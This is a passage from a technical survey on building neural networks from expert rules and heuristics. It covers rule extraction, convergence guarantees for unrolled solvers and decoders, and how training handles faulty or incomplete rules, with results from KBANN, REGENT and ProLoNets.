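where the error is how often the rule and the unit disagree, and the complexity depends on how long the rule would be if someone wrote out all its combinations. A larger β favours shorter rules. For one unit in a network that classified clothing, the best rule went from "5 of 13" to "3 of 4" and then to a single condition as β rose. Its error increased by about 70 per cent at the first change and was five times the original after the second.

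On a small promoter network with 25 hidden units and no built-in rules, the extracted rules predicted the hidden units' states with 89 per cent accuracy. The 99 per cent fidelity of Towell and Shavlik's rules is not directly comparable, because it measured final answers on training examples. In deeper image networks, many hidden units had no rule that was both short and accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found that many of the inputs to such a unit have a large combined effect, though each matters too little to appear in a rule. They conclude that it may be impossible to use rule extraction as a general way to explain the inside of a network.

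Saturating units, whose outputs tend towards one of two extreme values, produced simpler rules than units that only turn negative numbers into zero. This fits the assumption that units must be nearly on or off. It also suggests that a designer who plans to extract rules should choose the type of unit with that in mind.

The last layer was much easier to describe. For handwritten digits, short rules matched it 98.7 per cent of the time, and some rules needed only 3 of its 128 inputs. But a rule such as "the image is a 7 if units 12, 40 and 95 are on" explains little unless someone knows what those three units detect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a system called NeSyFOLD that produces more natural rules from trained image networks, for example that a picture shows a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. To write such a rule, a person or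 program must first find which part of the network responds to beds. In a network built from heuristics, the parts are labelled from the start, but the labels help only if they are still accurate after training.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the rules on 1,000 images that they had altered slightly to fool the digit network. The network misclassified all of them, while the most detailed extracted rules classified 376 correctly. These rules agreed with the last layer on almost every ordinary image, but disagreed with the network on more than a third of the altered ones. Like the promoter rules, they were a poor guide to the network's mistakes.

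### Language models and transformers

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) applies rule extraction to GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model. The rules are pairs of earlier and current words that activate a particular feature inside the model. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" can promote the answer "English". About 100 such rules each described most features fairly well, though the descriptions got worse in later layers. That is far more rules for a single feature than the nine for a whole network. Over a quarter of features also involved rules about the absence of a word. For instance, "Montreal" can suppress "English" where another Canadian city would promote it. Researchers who look only at texts that activate a feature easily miss such exceptions.

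On small transformers trained for simple tasks, extraction can recover something much closer to an algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) turns a trained transformer into a program, the reverse of what Tracr does. The first version of the program reproduces the network exactly if one rescaling step in the network can be replaced by a fixed formula, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then removes every part that has little effect on the answers and, wherever this works, replaces learned tables with simple operations such as "look at the previous position".

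This often produced short programs that a person can follow, such as programs for copying a sequence, matching brackets or finding the most common symbol. The transformers had learned these algorithms from data, so a readable result does not require a heuristic start. But the method succeeded only with models that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the other models rely on more tangled computations. They call a program faithful if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs, so a faithful program can still show the kind of disagreement that Towell and Shavlik found on mistakes.

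### Weights that are already rules

Most of these methods train a network freely and then look for rules that approximate it. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik planned instead to round the weights repeatedly during training, so that the network would stay readable throughout. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) takes a similar approach. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1 and the constants towards whole numbers. A unit that computes x + y − 1 is exactly "x and y", one that computes x + y is "x or y", and one that computes 1 − x is "not x". These are the operations of Łukasiewicz logic, which also allows values between true and false.

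A unit with whole-number weights can still be hard to read. For example, a unit that computes x + y + z − 1 is neither the "and" nor the "or" of its three inputs. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it computes "at least 2 of 3", an M-of-N rule. When a unit fits neither basic form, Leandro's method searches for the closest formula, so the reading can again be approximate. Training the weights to whole numbers is also difficult. Leandro compared three training methods on six datasets, and none was best on all of them. One always reached whole numbers, another did so only some of the time, and the third failed when many inputs mattered.

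Any formula in this logic can be written as such a network, so a designer could start from a heuristic and, if training succeeded, end with an exact formula. Leandro's networks start from weights near zero instead. On MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots by their features, training turned one of them into the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was 97.2 per cent accurate. The formula is exactly equivalent to the network, so a reader can use it to work out which robots the network misclassifies.

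## Which performance guarantees survive training

Anyone can test a heuristic before turning it into a network, which is why Rajagopal and colleagues refer to a "guaranteed baseline performance". Training then changes the network, so we need a further reason to believe the guarantee still holds.

### The average and the single case

Gradient descent protects the average loss on the training examples if its steps are small enough. Let L be this loss and ∇L its slope with respect to all the weights. Let β bound the curvature, so that the slope changes by at most β when the weights move a distance of 1. A step of size η takes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L, and

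L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖²

If the loss were linear, a gradient step with step size η would lower it by η‖∇L‖². Curvature of at most β can cancel no more than βη²/2 · ‖∇L‖² of this drop, so the loss cannot rise as long as η is below 2/β. For the one-weight network with the loss (2w − 6)², the curvature is 8, so no step size below 0.25 can raise the loss. From w = 1, a step size of 0.3 overshoots to w = 5.8 and raises the loss from 16 to 31.36.

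The inequality covers only the average error, so training can still make individual cases worse. Suppose a heuristic's errors on two cases are 0.1 and 1.0, and training changes them to 0.3 and 0.4. The mean squared error falls from 0.505 to 0.125, but the error on the first case triples. A user who chose the heuristic because it was nearly exact on cases like the first would lose that accuracy.

Something like this may have happened in the digit classifier of Rajagopal and colleagues. Accuracy rose for every digit, but a few kinds of mistake became more common. The share of 1s misclassified as 8s rose from 0.0 to 0.5 per cent, and the share of 6s misclassified as 8s rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The heuristic may already have misclassified these images as other digits, so the figures do not show that any image went from right to wrong.

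Ordinary training also breaks the conditions of the inequality. To save time, engineers usually compute each step from a small random batch of examples, and a step that improves results on the batch can worsen them on the rest. The inequality also doesn't cover new data. An engineer can recover part of the guarantee by testing the heuristic and the trained network on the same held-out examples and keeping the better one. With 10,000 test images, the digit classifier's gain of almost 20 points clearly shows that the trained network is better on average. But if ten of those images are of a rare kind, the trained network could fail on all ten and lose only 0.1 points of accuracy.

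### Solvers that keep the right answer

Some properties hold for every value of the trainable weights, so no training run can break them. Others hold only if the weights satisfy a condition, which a designer can build in. The trained Newton solver has one of each. Leaving out its choice among several candidates, one pass computes

new x = Σ bₗ · xₗ + Σ cₗ · F′(xₗ) − a · F(x)/F′(x)

where the xₗ are the current and earlier estimates, and a, b and c are weights (matrices, if there are several unknowns). Suppose the solver has reached a true root x\*, so that all these estimates equal x\*. Since F(x\*) = 0, the last term vanishes for any a. The pass returns x\* only if the b's add up to 1 (the identity matrix, for several unknowns) and the slope term adds up to zero at the root.

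Even a small violation of either condition can make the solver settle on the wrong value. When it computes the square root of 2 with a = 1, a weight of c = 0.01 on the current slope makes it settle at 1.443 rather than 1.414, however many passes it runs. Lowering b from 1 to 0.99 instead makes it settle at 1.400. Rajagopal and colleagues start with all c's at zero and an identity matrix for b, which satisfies both conditions if that matrix is applied to only one estimate, but nothing in the training keeps the conditions satisfied. A designer could enforce them by dropping the slope term and computing one of the b's as the identity minus the others.

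Changing the step weight a does not move the root, but it affects whether the solver converges to it. Close to an ordinary root, each pass multiplies the error by about 1 − a. With a = 0.5, the error halves. With a = 3, it doubles and changes sign, so the solver would stay at the root if it started there but would not converge to it from nearby.

The choice among candidates offers a stronger guarantee. The solver keeps whichever candidate brings F closest to zero, so if the current estimate were always one of the candidates, the size of F could never rise from one pass to the next, whatever the weights. Including the current estimate would add almost no computation, because the pass has already computed F there.

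Hsieh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, built a solver around a fixed point in this way. Their problems are partial differential equations, such as finding the steady temperature across a plate whose edges have fixed temperatures. The classical Jacobi method divides the plate into a grid and repeatedly replaces each point's temperature with the average of its four neighbours, plus a term for any heat source. If Ψ(u) is the result of one such pass on the temperatures u, the learned solver computes

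new u = Ψ(u) + G·H·(Ψ(u) − u)

H is a stack of trainable convolutions without added constants, and G sets the correction to zero at the edges. At the true solution, Ψ(u) = u, so the input to H is zero and its output is too. The solution therefore remains a fixed point for every H. Setting H = 0 gives the Jacobi method.

Convergence needs a separate condition, that repeated passes shrink the error to zero. If one Jacobi pass multiplies the error by a matrix T, one learned pass multiplies it by T + GHT − GH. Whether the error shrinks to zero depends on H, the grid and the shape of the plate, but not on the edge temperatures or heat sources, so one successful check covers every set of temperatures on that plate. For other shapes, Hsieh and colleagues had to rely on tests. They trained a version with three convolutions on a square of 16 by 16 points and ran it on grids of 64 by 64, including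 an L-shape and a plate with round holes. It converged in every test and needed about 42 per cent as many multiplications and additions as the Jacobi method. A larger version needed 18 to 49 per cent as many operations as multigrid, a much faster classical method.

Hsieh and colleagues write that there is no risk of incorrect results, because a solver that fails on a new shape does not converge. This is true if "converge" means reaching the same answer from every start. But if H cancelled the Jacobi update exactly, the temperatures would stop changing at once, whether or not they were correct. A user should therefore check whether Ψ(u) − u is near zero, which takes one ordinary pass.

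H estimates the remaining error from the size and pattern of the latest Jacobi update. Its individual weights may be hard to interpret, but their overall purpose is clear and a person can measure how well they serve it. The method requires an existing linear solver, which many nonlinear equations lack. *Convergence Guarantees for Gradient-Based Training of Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) proves a different kind of guarantee, that lazy training of a two-layer network reaches the lowest possible training loss for most linear equations. That loss measures the fit only at chosen points, so the result does not guarantee accuracy between them.

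A newer design also protects convergence. In *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025) add a learned term to each step of a classical optimiser and limit its size. The limit shrinks as γᵗ, possibly multiplied by a polynomial in t, where t is the number of steps and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and no polynomial, the limit at step 50 is about half a per cent of its original value. If each step of the classical method reduces the distance to a solution by at least the factor γ, the combined method converges at essentially the same rate, whatever weights training produces. For methods that sometimes move away from a solution before approaching it, such as Nesterov's accelerated descent, the learned term can be added only once every several steps, and the guaranteed rate is slightly worse.

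Martin and colleagues also prove the converse. Apart from some odd cases that keep jumping between solutions, every algorithm that converges at this rate equals the classical one plus such a shrinking term. Training can therefore keep the guarantee without excluding any good algorithm. But the result is discouraging for anyone trying to understand the network, because knowing that a solver has this form rules out almost nothing about how it works. The early steps, where the learned term is large, could follow any procedure. A more cautious approach, used in *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees* (2026), lets training choose only a setting of the classical solver.

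### Decoders that treat every message alike

An error-correcting code adds check bits to a message so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. The receiver uses these checks to correct errors caused by noise. Belief propagation, a classical decoder, starts by giving each bit a number whose sign shows the bit's more likely value and whose size shows the confidence in that value. Bits and checks then exchange such numbers for several passes. The method works poorly if the connections between bits and checks form many short loops, because a bit's own evidence returns to it and is counted as new.

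*Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning* (Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein, 2016) unrolls five passes of the classical decoder into a network and puts a trainable weight on each connection. With every weight at 1, the network makes the same decisions as the classical decoder. Training can then reduce the weight given to messages that have travelled around a loop.

If the noise affects 0s and 1s alike, belief propagation has the same error rate for every valid message, and training the weights preserves this symmetry. Sending a different valid message flips the signs of the starting numbers wherever the two messages differ. Each bit takes a weighted sum of numbers that are all about itself, so they flip together and the sum flips too, whatever the weights. Each check multiplies the numbers from all its bits except the one receiving the result. Two valid messages differ in an even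 number of bits in every check, so this product changes sign exactly when the messages differ in the receiving bit. Adding a trainable constant to a unit would break the symmetry, because the constant would not flip.

Because of this symmetry, Nachmani and colleagues could train on noisy copies of a single message, all zeros, although one of their codes has 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, valid messages. The symmetry also makes the trained network unusually predictable, because its measured error rate on the all-zero message holds for every other message at the same level and type of noise.

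Training improved the decoder by up to 0.75 decibels, so it could reach the same error rate with a signal about 16 per cent weaker. When the training loss included the output of every pass, not just the last, the gain reached 0.9 decibels, and five passes did as well as 50 passes of the classical decoder. For the longer codes, both decoders remained well short of the best possible one. Nachmani and colleagues argue that their network cannot be worse than belief propagation, since setting all its weights to 1 reproduces that method. This is true of the best weights, but training might stop at others. In their tests, the trained network's error rate was never higher than that of belief propagation.

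After training, the weights for one code ranged from −0.8 to 2.2. A weight of 0.5 can naturally be read as giving the message half the usual trust. A negative weight makes the decoder treat evidence for a 1 as evidence for a 0, and nothing in belief propagation explains why it should. *Artificial Intelligence Driven Channel Coding and Resource Optimization for Wireless Networks* (2026), a review, credits such decoders with the interpretability of the classical method, which fits their wiring and symmetry better than their weights.

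Later decoders let the weights depend on the received signal. *Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes one in which a small network sets the weights for each received word. On a code for long-distance optical fibre, it gained 0.8 decibels over an earlier neural decoder with about the same amount of computation. Such a decoder keeps the symmetry only if its choice of weights stays the same under the sign flips that come from sending a different message, so its designer has to build that in again. Ismail, Le Bidan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Variable Node Selection for Improved Multi-Round Belief Propagation Decoding*, keep belief propagation unchanged. If it fails to converge on an answer, their network selects which bits to disturb before the next attempt.

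### Layers that need not improve the answer

A classical iterative algorithm usually gets closer to the solution with each pass, so a user can stop it early or read its intermediate estimates. Unrolling keeps the passes as network layers, but after training the estimate may no longer improve with each layer.

One example is LISTA, Gregor and LeCun's trained version of ISTA. If b is the signal and the columns of a matrix A are the building blocks that describe it, each layer computes

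new x = shrink(W₁b + W₂x)

where "shrink" moves every entry towards zero by a threshold and sets the small ones to exactly zero. As *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) sets out, ISTA corresponds to W₁ = Aᵀ/s and W₂ = I − AᵀA/s, with s a scaling constant. LISTA trains both matrices and the threshold.

According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), LISTA's weights must meet certain conditions for the network to work for all sparse signals. As with the Newton solver, one can find such conditions by requiring a layer to leave the right answer unchanged. Without noise, b = Ax\*, so a layer that receives the right answer x\* computes shrink((W₁A + W₂)x\*). To return x\* for every sparse signal, W₁A + W₂ must be the identity and the threshold must be zero. ISTA's matrices meet the first condition exactly, but its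 threshold is above zero, so it converges to a slightly shrunken answer, the solution of the Lasso problem. Training W₁ and W₂ without constraints need not preserve either fixed point.

*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* proves a stronger result for the Lasso. If a deep LISTA network converges to the Lasso solution, its last layers must be ISTA steps with learned step sizes. A guarantee of convergence to that solution therefore also determines what the last layers compute, though not what the early layers compute.

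In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) unrolled gradient descent for a simple least-squares problem, put a small general-purpose network in each layer and trained only for a good final answer. On a test problem, the estimates moved in opposite directions and then jumped close to the solution in the last layer or two. When the researchers added noise at the third step, the network finished further from the solution than it had started, whereas ordinary gradient descent recovered. They acknowledge that such noise is unlikely in practice, but the result shows that the middle layers no longer hold successive estimates, so they have lost their unit meaning even though the final answer is good.

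Layers can still make steady progress after training. The 2018 paper on unfolded ISTA observes that accuracy gradually improves across LISTA's layers, which are much more restricted than those in Hadou and colleagues' example. Nachmani and colleagues scored their decoder after every pass, so training directly rewarded a usable answer each time. Hadou and colleagues instead train with a constraint that each layer must, on average, reduce the distance to the solution, or the size of the gradient, by a set fraction. This restored steady progress and resistance to noise in their example.

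A guarantee that holds on average still permits individual failures. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that if each layer makes progress only with probability 1 − δ, the chance that all K layers make progress can be as low as (1 − δ)ᴷ. With 20 layers and δ = 0.05, that is 36 per cent. Its proof therefore allows individual layers to fail and shows that the final error stays bounded, because later layers shrink the errors of earlier ones.

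### Falling back on the classical step

A designer can check the network's proposals while it runs instead of restricting training. *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for problems in which any local minimum is also a global one. At each pass, the network proposes a new estimate y. The program then calculates how far a classical step would move y, a distance that is zero only at a solution. If this distance is sufficiently below a reference value based on earlier passes, the program accepts y. Otherwise it discards y and takes the classical step from the old estimate.

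The reference value lags behind because, as Heaton and colleagues note, some of the best learned solvers get worse for a few passes before they get better, and a strict check would lose much of the benefit of training. With the lag, the estimates can get worse for a while but eventually approach the set of solutions. The proof assumes nothing about the learned weights, but it requires that the classical method converge by itself and that its steps grow without limit as the distance from the solutions increases.

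In one test, Heaton and colleagues trained a relative of LISTA on signals with about 10 per cent non-zero entries, then ran it on signals with about 20 per cent non-zero entries and larger values. The network diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, using the classical step only at passes 2, 7 and 12. In another test the safeguard never acted, because the learned steps also worked on the unfamiliar data. On familiar data, most of the learned solvers reduced computation by several orders of magnitude.

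This guarantee is close to what a user of heuristic initialisation would want from a baseline, because the user knows the answer will eventually be right even if the learned part is unreadable. But getting there can take many more passes than the network has layers, and on bad inputs the user gets roughly the classical method plus the extra computation for the checks. The guarantee also depends on having a quick test of whether an estimate is good. An equation solver has one, but a digit classifier does not, because no formula can confirm that an image shows a 7.

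### Losing a good policy early in fine-tuning

The descent inequality assumes a fixed set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the network's own actions, so changing its policy (its way of choosing actions) also changes what it trains on. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that this feedback can destroy a good starting policy before the network gets to use it.

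In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The starting network could do the last two stages but not the first two. Practising hammering changed weights that the later stages also relied on, and after 100,000 steps the network's success rate at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero. When it reached that stage again, it relearned the skill slowly and in a different form. Plain fine-tuning did no better overall than starting from random weights. Undoing every update that lowered the total success rate would not have helped at first, because the network was not reaching the later stages, so forgetting them did not lower that rate.

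In the dungeon game NetHack, a network learned to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program and the best rule-based player, from 115 billion moves. The network was not a direct translation of the program, and unlike AutoAscend, it rarely left the first level. It scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the network's original policy in situations encountered during fine-tuning, the score rose to more than 10,000.

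The result depends on which behaviour the penalty protects. On the robot task, the best method was to rehearse the original policy's actions in situations from the later stages. With it, the network completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time. A penalty on changing important weights, similar to the L2-SP penalty, helped less there and worked poorly in NetHack. Rehearsal is easy with a translated heuristic, because the designer can run the original program on any situation and record what it does. But Wołczyk and colleagues warn that all these methods can do harm if the starting policy is poor, because they also preserve its mistakes.

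## What happens when the heuristic is wrong or incomplete

A designer who starts from a poor heuristic may hope that training will correct it, or at least discard it and leave a network no worse than one that started at random. To test this, researchers need a task whose correct rules they know, so that they can damage the rules and see what training does. Towell and Shavlik did this in 1993 on the MONKS problems, two artificial classification tasks.

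### Damaging rules on purpose

The MONKS problems describe 432 imaginary robots by head shape, body shape, jacket colour, what the robot holds, whether it smiles and whether it wears a tie. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it belongs if exactly two of these six conditions are true: its head is round, its body is round, it smiles, it holds a sword, its jacket is red, and it wears a tie. The second problem is harder; in an earlier comparison of learning programs, nine of 23 solved the first problem perfectly and four of 25 solved the second.

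Towell and Shavlik made five damaged versions of the correct rules for the first problem and 15 for the second. They deleted conditions, added unnecessary ones or swapped a correct condition for an unnecessary one. In the first problem they also reversed conditions, and in the second they changed the required number, for example to "exactly four" or "at least three". They used KBANN to translate each version into a network, trained it on a small share of the robots and tested it on all 432. If the network made any mistakes, they started again with a slightly larger training set.

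The networks recovered from all five versions of the first problem. On the second, seven of the 15 versions left the network unable to fit even its training data. Swapping one condition was enough to cause this. The networks also failed if the rule required exactly four or exactly five matches, or if it accepted any number of matches from some minimum upwards. (Taken literally, this list comes to at least eight versions, so one of them presumably did not fail.)

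An ordinary network with random weights and one hidden layer reliably learned the first problem from 39 per cent of the robots and the second from 47 per cent. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a KBANN network with bad rules would fall back on learning this way. Instead, they report, it got stuck in local minima, which are sets of weights where no small change reduces the error, although better weights exist elsewhere. They found this moderately surprising, because none of the damage to the rules was particularly severe. Even a network that recovered could need more data than one that started with random weights, and on one version of the first problem it needed about half of the robots.

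The ordinary network also had a different architecture, so the experiment does not show whether the bad rules did harm through the weights or the structure. Some arithmetic suggests they did harm through both.

### Why some mistakes are permanent

The simplest translation of the damaged rule "at least three of the six conditions" is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of the conditions and compares it with a threshold. No choice of weights can make this unit compute "exactly two". Suppose it switches on for a robot with only a round head and a round body, and also for a robot with only a smile and a sword. Their weighted sums then total more than twice the threshold. A robot with only these four features and a robot with none of the six have weighted sums with the same total, so the unit must also switch on for at least one of them, although neither meets exactly two conditions.

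Towell and Shavlik do not show these networks. But if KBANN translated the rule this way, training failed because no setting of the network's weights gave a good solution, not because it got stuck before reaching one. The network needed another unit to detect three or more matches and count against the conclusion, and gradient descent does not add units.

The "exactly N" versions should have enough units. One detects at least N matches, another detects at least N + 1, and the output requires the first to be active and the second inactive. Training only has to move the thresholds. The table shows how many robots each damaged rule classifies correctly before training, when applied as strict logic. It also shows the slope of the more responsive of the two units for a robot with two matches, assuming KBANN's usual weight of 4 for each condition. The slope is a(1 − a), where a is the unit's output.

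| Damaged rule | Correct before training (of 432) | Slope at two matches | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one | 198 | 0.105 | yes |
| Exactly three | 177 | 0.105 | yes |
| Exactly four | 241 | 0.0025 | no |
| Exactly five | 279 | 0.00005 | no |

A heuristic's starting performance is a poor guide to whether training can repair it. The two rules that started with more correct answers were the ones that training could not repair. The network has to learn to accept the 142 robots with exactly two matches. Under "exactly three", such a robot only just misses the first unit's threshold, so the unit outputs 0.12 and training can easily raise it. Under "exactly four", the output is 0.002 and the unit is saturated, meaning its slope is so small that hardly any correction gets through. The 49 robots with four matches, which this rule wrongly accepts, produce strong corrections, but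 these push the network to accept fewer robots. The network could plausibly end up rejecting every robot, since that gives the right answer for 290 of them.

The promoter network, which learned to ignore the biologists' rules about the shape of the DNA, had a more fortunate kind of error to repair. With KBANN's constants, the promoter unit has a weight of 4 for each of its two conditions, contact and shape, and a threshold of 6. To drop the shape condition, training has to lower its weight to 0 and the threshold to 2. The unit's outputs on the way are:

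| Shape weight and threshold | Contact only | Shape only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The only answer that changes is the one that needs to, and it improves at every step. Towell and Shavlik mention that KBANN tends to work slightly better when the rules are too strict. The promoter rules were too strict, since they rejected all 106 examples.

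Missing rules are harder to repair. Suppose a conclusion follows from "B and C" or from "D and E", but the expert knew only the first rule, so the network has one unit for it. By the same arithmetic as with the robots, one unit cannot compute both. The best it can do is something like

3B + 3C + 2D + 2E > 5.5

which is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases and fails only when D and E are true alone. That is a clear improvement on the original rule, which misses three cases. But a person who reads the new rule will conclude that D and E matter only if B or C is also true, which is false. The expert's rule was correct as far as it went, and training has mixed it up with half of another one.

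Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warn that if rules are missing, training can corrupt the rules that were right. Giunchiglia and colleagues say in their survey that this often happens in KBANN. For someone who wants to understand the network, this may be worse than getting stuck, because a stuck network visibly fails on its training data, while one with corrupted rules can score well.

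### Letting the network grow

One remedy for an incomplete rule set is to add units during training. A 1993 system by Fletcher and Obradovic freezes the translated rules and builds new units beside them. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, it can learn new rules without corrupting the old ones and performs well even if the original set is severely incomplete. But freezing also preserves bad rules, and Opitz and Shavlik point out that it gives up one of KBANN's strengths, its ability to remove conditions that do not belong.

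Their own method, TopGen, keeps all the weights trainable and searches for places where a new unit would help. After training the KBANN network, it uses the training examples to estimate how often each unit is wrongly off and how often it is wrongly on. If an "any of these" unit is off too often, TopGen gives it a new input unit, which training can turn into a missing rule. If an "all of these" unit is on too often, the new input unit becomes an extra condition. In the other two cases, TopGen adds a new unit beside the old one and another above them to combine the two. In the example with B, C, D and E, it could keep the "B and C" unit, add a unit beside it that learns "D and E", and join them with an "or". TopGen trains each enlarged network and continues from the best one so far.

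TopGen outperformed KBANN on several tasks, but it stopped improving after trying 10 to 30 networks. Every network it tries contains the original one, so a badly organised set of rules stays in place however many units TopGen adds. *An Anytime Approach to Connectionist Theory Refinement* (Opitz, 1995) calls these changes "local" and presents a second method, REGENT, as a search for "global" ones.

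REGENT keeps a population of 20 networks, all of them variations on the translated rules. To make new ones, it either adds units as TopGen does or recombines two existing networks. To recombine them, it divides each parent's hidden units into two groups, then builds one new network from the parents' first groups and another from their second groups. It tends to put strongly linked units in the same group, to keep rules intact. For example, if a unit has a link of weight 4 to a unit already in the first group and one of weight 1 to a unit in the second, it joins the first group with probability 0.8. REGENT then trains the new networks and keeps those that do well on examples it has set aside.

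Opitz and Shavlik tested REGENT on three DNA tasks, one of which used a newer version of the promoter data and rules. Each run tried 500 networks and took about four days of computing. They also ran REGENT with a population of random networks instead of rule-based ones.

| Task | Hidden units, KBANN / REGENT | REGENT's error (%), from rules / from random networks | Error reduction from KBANN (%) |
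| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters | 31 / 75 | 4.2 / 5.1 | 33 |
| Splice junctions | 21 / 32 | 4.1 / 6.3 | 22 |
| Ribosome binding sites | 18 / 70 | 8.2 / 9.7 | 12 |

Compared with TopGen, REGENT reduced the error by 21, 17 and 10 per cent. Starting from random networks gave significantly more errors in every task, so the rules were still useful when the search could change the structure. Opitz and Shavlik add that this assumes the rules are not "malicious", meaning that they do not encourage the network to rely on chance patterns in the data. They suggest running REGENT with and without the rules to find out how much the rules help.

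These gains make the network harder to read. The promoter network more than doubled in size, and Opitz and Shavlik found that large parts of such networks did nothing or duplicated other parts. They proposed pruning the final network but had not tried it. The added units also have no names, and recombination can change what the named units mean. When a unit that requires all of its conditions to hold loses some of its inputs, REGENT adjusts the threshold so that the unit requires all of the remaining conditions, which are fewer than the expert wrote.

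### Faulty decision trees

In reinforcement learning, a bad heuristic can also keep the network from getting the experience it needs. Silva and Gombolay's ProLoNets are networks that start from experts' decision trees, and with correct trees they scored higher on average than randomly initialised copies. The researchers then added mistakes to the trees by reversing the signs of about 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the weights, thresholds and action values. For example, reversing the weight in the rule "move left if the cart is right of the centre" lowers the probability of moving left from 0.88 to 0.12 when the cart is at position 2.

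The table gives the average total reward after such damage, in thousands:

| Task | Correct tree | 5% faulty | 10% faulty | 15% faulty | Random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balancing | 449 | 426 | 369 | 424 | 401 |
| Moon landing | 86 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| StarCraft II battle | 8.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 | −1.3 |

In the StarCraft battle, the mistakes hurt performance substantially, but even the worst tree did far better than a random start. In the moon landing, a 5 per cent rate of mistakes removed the tree's whole advantage over a random start. The faulty trees averaged below the random start, but results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. In pole balancing, the mistakes had no consistent effect.

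ProLoNets can also grow by adding questions to the tree. The program keeps a second, deeper copy of the tree, with a new random question in place of each final action. It plays with the shallow copy but trains both. Suppose the shallow tree is split 50 to 50 between two actions at some point, and the deeper one has learned a question there that makes the split 95 to 5 for one answer and 5 to 95 for the other. The program then adds that question to the shallow tree. In the moon landing task, a correct tree that could not grow scored only 49, while in the StarCraft battle growth made almost no difference.

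But adding units can also hurt performance. In the full game of StarCraft, Silva and Gombolay found that trees with many weights often got worse quickly, presumably because many small changes add up. Smaller trees stayed closer to the expert's plan and still improved. A designer therefore has to provide enough units to repair the heuristic, but not so many that training gradually erases it.

They also tested heuristics from fifteen people with no special training, mostly computer science students, who chose from ready-made conditions and actions to tell two drones how to follow two wildfires. The score was the negative distance from the fires, so zero was perfect. The participants' decision trees had a median score of −23 before training and −7.9 afterwards, while networks with random weights went from −87 to −52. So the typical untrained tree did better than a trained network that had started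 with random weights. Some of the instructions may well have contained mistakes, since one participant, summing up the policy afterwards, had the drone move east if the fire was to the west.

Silva and Gombolay write that in the worst case the start "falls back to random". Towell and Shavlik hoped for the same, but the MONKS networks did worse than that. ProLoNets may be safer because their decisions start out soft. The reversed cart rule outputs 0.12 at position 2, where the slope is still large enough for training to correct it. But Silva and Gombolay did not test missing conditions, only reversed signs, and they claim only that a network can overcome a worse-than-random start "in simple domains".

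### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, objects to built-in knowledge even if it is correct. He argues from 70 years of AI research that such knowledge always helps at first, then stops helping and eventually holds progress back, while general methods that can use more computation overtake it. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding in the 1990s, and Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

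Someone who favours heuristic initialisation can reply that these hand-built designs were mostly fixed. A hand-written edge detector stays the same however many images it processes, but a network that starts with one can change it during training. Sutton does not discuss this case, but he concedes that using knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they do in practice, because researchers have limited time and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method.

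Some of the evidence fits Sutton's account. The text classifiers that Jiang and colleagues built from search patterns did far better than an ordinary network on airline questions when labels were scarce, but not when all the data was used. TopGen stopped improving because it always kept the original structure. REGENT fits the account less well, since it used much more computation and still did better with the rules than without them. However, the datasets were small, and a search of 500 networks is small by current standards. More computation might also have changed the result in the full game of StarCraft, where the randomly initialised network never won but might have started to with far more practice. Silva and Gombolay answer that many researchers do not have access to years of computing time for random exploration. Sutton's argument is about the long run, in which computation keeps getting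 cheaper, so both can be right.

The MONKS results show when the reply about unlearning fails. Training can remove a mistake only if the network has enough units to represent something better and can get there in small steps that each lower the error. More examples do not help a network that cannot fit the ones it has. Sutton also holds that the world is endlessly complex, so people should build in methods for discovering things instead of what they have already discovered. If he is right, almost every heuristic for a real task will lack some rules, and training is worst at repairing that kind of flaw.

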